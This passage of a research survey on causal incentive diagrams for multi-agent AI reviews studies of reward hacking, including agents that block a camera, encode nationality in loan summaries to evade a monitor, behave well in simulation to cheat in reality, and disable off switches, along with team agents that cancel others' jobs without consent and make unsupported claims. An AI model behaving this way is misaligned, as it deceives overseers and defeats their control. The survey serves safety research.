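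The third task was a small grid world. An agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the first box go in. Ordinary agents learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. MONA agents pushed in a single box, as intended, and MONA also retrained an agent that initially blocked the camera every time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between ordinary and MONA agents.

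### Approval that brings the incentive back

The results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval of each summary on the decision a separate, frozen model made after reading it. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that this model's decisions would depend on nationality, even though the model wasn't told the applicant's nationality. This form of approval restored a path from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to the agent's reward.

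The ranker could regain its incentive in the same way. Suppose its step ends when it shows the content, and an overseer's judgement replaces the notification credit. If the overseer considers both kinds of content equally useful, balanced content still scores 3 more. If the overseer runs the notifier on each user and awards 10 for every message, the scores are 5 and 8 again.

*MONA* describes a range of possible approval methods. At the safest end, overseers predict how useful an action would be if they had to finish the task themselves. At the other end, they replay the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* has begun to map this range experimentally by testing learned approval signals.

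The safer methods reduce performance, because an agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. The researchers give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which experts at first took for a blunder. MONA can still improve on imitation. If the approval equals the value that an expert's own policy would achieve after the action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Even so, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, because they considered monitoring adequate for those systems.

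MONA's effect when several agents learn at once remains unclear. The researchers built a series of auctions in which two agents could collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. They expected ordinary training to produce this collusion and MONA to prevent it. During ordinary training, the agents found ways to exchange information, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. But they settled into competitive bidding under both methods, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

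### Changing the game to meet a specification

Designers can also change the game itself and let every agent optimise as usual. Mishra and colleagues prove that their four basic operations are sound (each is a valid causal intervention) and complete (a sequence of them can produce any other intervention). The simplest sequence in the proof adds every variable of the new game, removes every variable of the old one, and sets how each agent chooses its rule. Designers can therefore describe any change using these operations, but they still have to work out which change would help and whether they could carry it out.

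Suppose the ranker's designers require that no more than 20% of users be agitated in any equilibrium. Each operation offers a way to meet this limit. In the table, the ranker's content reward and notification credit are separate utility nodes, and both components are assumed to retrain after the change.

| Operation | Example | Ranker's reward for balanced content | Ranker's reward for sensational content | Notifier's reward in equilibrium |
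|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix how a variable behaves | Hide the user's mood from the notifier | 3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Fix a mechanism | Cut the notification credit from 10 to 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Add a variable | Charge the ranker 4 for sensational content | 5 | 4 | −0.2 |
| Remove a variable | Remove the notification credit | 3 | 0 | −0.2 |

All four changes lead the ranker to choose balanced content. Hiding the mood reduces the notifier's performance more than the other changes do, because the notifier can no longer help the users who are agitated anyway.

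Mishra and colleagues work through a specification for the original hiring game, which requires workers to be at least as likely to get a job in every equilibrium after the change as in any equilibrium before it. Everyone already gets a job in two of the three kinds of equilibrium, so the change has to guarantee everyone a job. The unchanged game doesn't meet the specification because, in the third kind of equilibrium, the algorithm rejects a fifth of the applicants without degrees. The paper's solution is to move the game to a town where everyone is hard-working, so that the firm hires every applicant in every equilibrium.

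Mishra and colleagues say that designers can rarely change people's temperaments. Designers could instead hide degrees from the hiring algorithm, which Mishra and colleagues discuss as an example of keeping information from an agent. They point out that, as a side effect, the best hiring rule no longer depends on who goes to university. With half of all workers hard-working, this change would also meet the jobs specification. The firm would hire everyone and nobody would pay for a degree, as with the announced lottery.

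An analyst checking a specification like this has to find every equilibrium before and after the change. Mishra and colleagues' algorithm for predicting a change's effects is intractable in general, and they apply it only to small teaching examples.

### Guiding one agent to steer the others

A designer may want to add an incentive if a system could settle into a poor equilibrium. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two logistics companies that share a warehouse and can each save space or favour speed.

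| | B saves space | B favours speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A saves space** | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| **A favours speed** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

In the two equilibria without randomisation, the companies either both save space or both favour speed. If company A receives a bonus of 3 for saving space, it does better to save space whatever B does, getting 12 rather than 6 if B saves space and 6 rather than 5 if B favours speed. B's best reply is also to save space, so rewarding A alone is enough to reach the better outcome. A bonus of 1 would not be enough, because A would still lose by switching to saving space while B favoured speed.

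Liu and colleagues represent the guidance in a MAID as an extra decision node with an arrow into the chosen agent's decision. In their experiments, the added module turned the agent's observations and the extra reward for a secondary goal into a signal for the agent's policy. In the navigation task, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and the secondary goal was to approach a particular landmark. In Hanabi, where players see their partners' cards but not their own, the secondary goal was to follow a convention of warning a partner who holds a five, since each five is unique and the team cannot replace it.

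Across five runs, guiding one agent produced better results on the main task than two existing methods that give every agent an extra reward but teach no convention. Guiding all the agents in the same way gave similar results on the main task, but they often followed the convention less well. The method also beat the alternatives in four-player Hanabi. Its advantage in following a convention disappeared when the researchers added noise to the observations only after training.

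The relevance graph did not determine which agent to guide, so the researchers chose one by hand. In a navigation team with one very fast agent, guiding one of the slower agents worked slightly better. They attribute this to the two slower agents' difficulty coordinating with each other.

An engineer could also steer the ranker by changing the notifier's reward. If the notifier received an extra 1.5 for holding its message when a user was agitated, its net reward would be -0.5 for holding and -1 for sending. It would never send anything, and the ranker would choose balanced content. The 20% of users who became agitated anyway would get no message.

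### What the designers have to know

The remedies require different knowledge, and each can leave some harm in place.

| Remedy | What designers must know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Which variable to protect, and what it would have been under the default | Harmful side effects on that variable |
| MONA | Where a step ends, and how to judge an action before seeing its results | Manipulation within one step, including of the overseer |
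| Changing the game | The payoffs, the probabilities, and which agents will learn of the change | A wrong number can leave the incentive in place |
| Guiding one agent | The structure of the whole diagram, a better outcome to aim for, and whom to guide | Guidance that is too weak leaves the poor equilibrium |

Errors in the numbers matter more for some remedies than for others. Suppose that engineers cut the ranker's notification credit to 4.5, below the threshold of 5 that they calculated. If sensational content actually agitates 90% of users, not 80%, the threshold is 3/0.7, or about 4.3, and the ranker will keep showing it. The path-specific score would still put balanced content 3 ahead, because it gives both kinds of content the same notification credit. Under MONA, nobody would need to know the percentage, but the overseer would have to recognise from the content alone that it was likely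 to upset people.

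## 2020 to 2026: what a diagram drawn before deployment can miss

The engineers' cut to the ranker's notification credit, to 4.5, failed because one probability in their diagram was wrong. Better measurement would have prevented that failure, but a diagram can also contain errors that measuring its probabilities will not reveal.

### Effects that nobody drew

The ranker's diagram covers a single visit. Suppose the notification credit is 4, so that balanced content earns the ranker 3.8 and sensational content 3.2. Suppose also that a user who sees sensational content today is 20 percentage points more likely to be agitated tomorrow, whatever the ranker shows then. Showing sensational content loses the ranker 0.6 today but gains it 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 tomorrow. Over ten days, always showing sensational content earns the ranker 39.2, and always showing balanced content earns it 38. The diagram has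 no node for tomorrow's mood, so no test on the diagram could find this incentive.

How engineers train a ranker partly determines whether it would act on the incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise performance, and revealed if the learner would pick the behaviour up given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

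In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next step's reward by 1. The researchers set their agents to maximise only the current reward, so the agents should defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many agents now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The rewards were the same, and each agent still maximised only its current one. But an agent that kept cooperating benefited from its own earlier moves, so it scored well and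 was copied.

A prediction task gave a similar result. Learners predicted two random numbers at each step, and a deliberately high prediction for one removed all the variation in the other at the next step. With population-based training, learners often gave up accuracy on the current step to make the next one easier to predict. In a simulation of news recommendation, the same training method improved accuracy faster but also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a trial with a weak model could miss it.

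Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that each one's investment would benefit the next learner. This mostly removed the unwanted behaviour in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

They point out that Everitt and colleagues' diagrams identify which incentives are present, but that an incentive can be present and stay hidden. One could reply that the two training methods need different diagrams. Population-based training is a second optimiser, which selects for scores that already include the effects of earlier choices. A diagram that included it would have a path from today's choice, through tomorrow's state, to that score. This is a fair reply, but the engineer would have to recognise that a tuning procedure is an optimiser and consider how today's choice affects tomorrow's users.

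It also doesn't explain one result. Three of five runs of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time without population-based training, even though no part of the training took more than one step into account. Because the agents tended to repeat their moves, their estimates gave extra weight to cooperating after cooperating and to defecting after defecting, so they underestimated the value of defecting.

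### The algorithm decides which diagram applies

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) accept that a system's diagram can differ from the one its learning algorithm optimises. They studied agents whose actions someone else may override, worked out which diagram each of several algorithms in effect optimises, and tested their predictions by training agents.

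In their main experiment, an agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other setting. It can complete the task properly, which earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earns 1 point more in either setting. Aborting loses 3 points. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy and forces it to abort if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same policy. The expected rewards below follow from the payoffs.

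| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning values an action as if the agent could freely take the best action afterwards. Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent's own policy will choose the next action. Both methods therefore ignore the supervisor, who catches their agents every time. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually taken next, so it anticipates later overrides but not an override of the current action. Evolution strategies score whole policies by their total reward, and the winning policy behaves well in simulation, which lets it cheat in reality.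 An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would have an expected total reward of 1.8.

The same division appeared in two small grid worlds, with 15 runs each. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch, but they drank a whisky that made their later moves erratic. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky and disabled the switch.

These results support the diagrams if the analyst draws the right one. An engineer who knew the reward and the environment but not the algorithm could not have predicted which agents would deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt also see this as an opportunity, because designers can choose an algorithm that keeps an agent from taking its overseers into account. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable in the main experiment, despite the low rewards, because these agents make the flaw obvious. But each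 experiment trained one agent in a tiny world for at least ten million steps, and few language models get that close to an optimum.

### Models that are not optimal for their reward

An accident in the loan experiment in *MONA* shows how far a trained model can be from optimal. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so training rewarded the model for mentioning an applicant's nationality. An optimal agent would have mentioned it openly, which would have earned the extra reward and made the right loan decision easy. The ordinary agent kept hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, and that this limited what it tried.

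Rewards for influencing other models have had mixed results too. *MAPoRL* (2025) trains language models together to collaborate, with bonuses for affecting one another's answers. Increasing the bonus for wrong answers that help other models do better later raised the corresponding measure of influence by 17.2%, but increasing the bonus for persuading others with correct answers lowered its measure by 1.32%. A diagram would show a path from influence to reward in both cases.

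Many deployed agents never train on the payoffs they face and only read about them in a prompt. According to *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), it is untested whether language-model agents reason strategically over incentives at all. For such agents, an equilibrium is a guess about how the model will respond to a description of the payoffs.

Even a model that is optimal throughout training may have learned a goal other than the intended one. As long as the notifier messages agitated users and nobody else, a ranker whose goal is notifications behaves the same as one whose goal is agitated users. Once informed that the notifier had stopped sending messages, the first ranker would switch to balanced content, while the second would keep agitating users. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two rewards if both rewards have the same optimal policies in every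 situation that training covers. They prove that if a second reward fits the training equally well but favours very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that could produce any agent optimal in training may produce one that pursues the second reward in new situations.

An incentive analysis can be defended as a narrower claim about what training reinforces. *MONA* says only that its method removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would create. It adds that a model given a "character" by its developers may pursue reward hacks that training does not directly encourage. Engineers can also reduce the ambiguity by training the ranker alongside several notifiers, some of which ignore moods, which would distinguish a preference for notifications from one for agitation.

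### Whether a system has goals to draw

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and another model could fit the same system differently.

Part of their argument is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse heading for cheese may want this piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and may take the same route in each case. They also criticise the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, which is based on how well behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it optimises a goal. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so the measure cannot distinguish searching for cheese from wandering at random.

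They then put two mice in the maze. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so each has to reason about how the other reasons. Rajcic and Søgaard say the causal graph now contains cycles. They say MAIDs can handle this, but only with strong assumptions such as common knowledge, and with computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The example is flawed because the mice choose simultaneously, yet each observes the other's choice. If they choose simultaneously, the MAID has no arrow between their decisions and no cycle. Only the relevance graph is cyclic, and Koller and Milch's algorithm can handle that. As in the road game, the computation need not grow exponentially. The objection to assuming common knowledge is stronger. Incomplete-information diagrams relax that assumption, but only if the analyst can specify every agent's beliefs.

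Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. This classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they concede that the type of classifier may be partly responsible for the result. The result has little bearing on MAIDs, which rely on rewards and behaviour. Testing each network on examples from both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned.

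Their point about describing goals is stronger. Before training, an engineer can read the ranker's reward in the code. After training, the engineer may want to know what the ranker would do with a new notifier, but the ranker's past behaviour fits several goals. Each further test can rule out some of these goals, but others with subtler differences will remain.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating these models as useful heuristics, as long as the assumptions are stated and the settings are suitable. They would prefer to observe how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents, though they acknowledge that such simulations may go out of date as people change how they use agents. Simulations also require existing agents, whereas an engineer can draw a diagram before the agents are built.

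### Honesty that rewards cannot guarantee

The same ambiguity between goals lies behind Friedl and colleagues' theorem that feedback on a model's answers may teach it to predict its evaluator instead of answering honestly. Let $Y$ be the fact in question, $D$ the model's answer and $E$ the evaluator's judgement. The model earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise:

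$$U = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad D = \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid \mathbf{Pa}(E)),$$

where $\mathbf{Pa}(E)$ is what the evaluator observes. The fact itself affects the reward only through those observations.

The theorem assumes an evaluator that is reliable in training but not everywhere, and a training method that does not favour any agent over another that does equally well in training. It does not establish how likely a dishonest agent is. Real training methods probably do favour some agents over others, and the theorem would not apply to a method that favoured honest ones.

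The companion theorem, on evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training, has a narrower scope. Random mistakes need not make a model dishonest, because the model cannot learn to predict them. The proof covers almost all environments that have one decision and one reward and meet two conditions. The best policy must depend on the environment's probabilities, and the answer must not affect anything else that the reward depends on. The second condition excludes a stock forecast that moves the market and the ranker, whose content changes users' moods.

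Both theorems assume that the model and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, and that the model is right about what it observes. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under similar conditions, the honest answers of a sufficiently informed and capable model are exactly the true ones. For such a model, rewarding truth does reward honesty, as long as the evaluator can recognise the truth.

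An engineer can see from a diagram where this condition fails. In the product with a search tool, a writer and a grader, the grader does not observe whether a document is accurate, so the writer's reward depends on accuracy only through what the grader can detect. The diagram cannot show what the writer will do when the grader is fooled.

### Failures in teams of language models

Two studies from late 2026 compared teams of language-model agents with single agents doing the same work. The researchers gave the agents instructions instead of training them on separate rewards, so anyone drawing a MAID of these teams has to treat the instructions as rewards.

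In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave teams of AI agents tasks with a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be met. A team had one manager, who divided up the work, and eight coders. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than \$1,000 per patient. Treatment cost \$4,000 and discharge \$500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so treating only the 27 needed to meet the safety goal and discharging everyone else would cost \$1,445 per patient on average.

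Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. All the teams on a given task had the same structure and instructions, so a single diagram would describe them all and could not have predicted which models would do badly.

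The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it missed cases, and to fix it if they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

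A diagram could have flagged this, depending on how the analyst drew the rewards. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the agents as working towards a shared goal. A MAID treats such a team as a single agent, so it would show no conflict of interest. If each coder is instead rewarded for finishing an assigned module, no path leads from the patients' outcomes to any coder's reward, and the diagram shows that no coder has a reason to test the whole program. The second drawing fits the behaviour better, but an engineer would have had to choose it before seeing the results.

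The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one coder authority to fix safety problems in any module. In the second drawing, this change adds the missing reward. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the whole system's safety. On ten consulting tasks, adding an independent ethics lead also made up for the gap the researchers found with Opus 4.1.

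In the other study, each agent served a different user, so a diagram would show the agents with different rewards from the start. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a limited resource, and compared one coordinator serving all the users with a team of agents that could message one another. The table gives results for two Claude models.

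| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls: urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

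When agents share a computing budget, one can help its user by cancelling other people's jobs, and a diagram would show the path from that action to the user's benefit. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did, although the path was the same for all of them.

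A diagram would not have shown the inactivity in larger teams, because an agent that submits no jobs gets nothing for its user, and self-interested agents would be expected to rush for the budget. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. With the Claude models, adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

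The clinic was fully booked, so an agent could get an urgent patient seen only by moving a routine appointment. Self-interested agents would again be expected to push more than the researchers observed. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a waiting list or self-care advice instead, and Opus 5's often booked a later day. Missing information explains only part of this. When facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the facts for 80% of the patients the Opus 5 teams failed. Stricter instructions on booking and on using information from other callers raised Opus 5's success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

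A carefully drawn diagram could have caught one failure in the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip. One user in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94–99% of the episodes that ended in an order, someone had sent the request to the ordering agent, but the agent had the request in view when it ordered in only 47–67%. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when they had it in view, and 19–36% when they did not. When the request was out of view, the information edge from the message to the order was missing. An engineer who drew that edge because the agents could message one another would have missed the problem. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% in plain reruns.

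Agents in this setting also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the episodes with Claude teams. A diagram would include a path from one agent's message to another's decision, so it would allow for an incentive to mislead. The study does not show that the claims helped the agents that made them.

Information that looks useless in a diagram can also matter. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment with groups of nine agents and up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6 jobs on average when the agents received no number in their prompts, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. The agents requested one option, A, about equally often with shared and different numbers, so the improvement came from how the requests were divided within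 each group. An analyst might well delete a private number as ignorable, like the prettier sign in the restaurant example, and so miss what helped the agents make different choices.

### Diagrams compared with trained systems

None of these team studies set out to test a diagram. Langlois and Everitt tested diagrams, but with one agent at a time. *MONA* compares a theorem about control incentives with trained language models, and the main results agree with the theorem. A further check suggests that a short trial can miss more elaborate behaviour. Early in ordinary training on the loan task, the model found a trick that needed little coordination between its summary and its later decision. Later in training, it found a better trick that depended on coordinating the two.

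Uesato and colleagues correctly predicted that ordinary agents would tamper with their feedback, but they derived the prediction from an analysis of the learning algorithms' updates, not from a graph. Liu and colleagues' experiments with several learning agents fit the relevance graph but do not isolate its effect. *MONA*'s two-agent auctions did not produce the expected collusion.

Two searches of preprints published since June 2024 found no experiment that derived the incentives between separately rewarded components from a diagram, trained all the components, and compared their behavior with those incentives. The ranker and notifier would suit such a test because their diagram and payoffs already give the notification credit above which the ranker should switch to sensational content. That threshold is 5 with a fully trained notifier and 10 with the half-trained one, and the ranker should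 never switch if the notifier cannot see moods. Researchers could train two small networks at a range of credits to see where the switch occurs, then repeat the experiment with language models, for which the outcome is much harder to predict.
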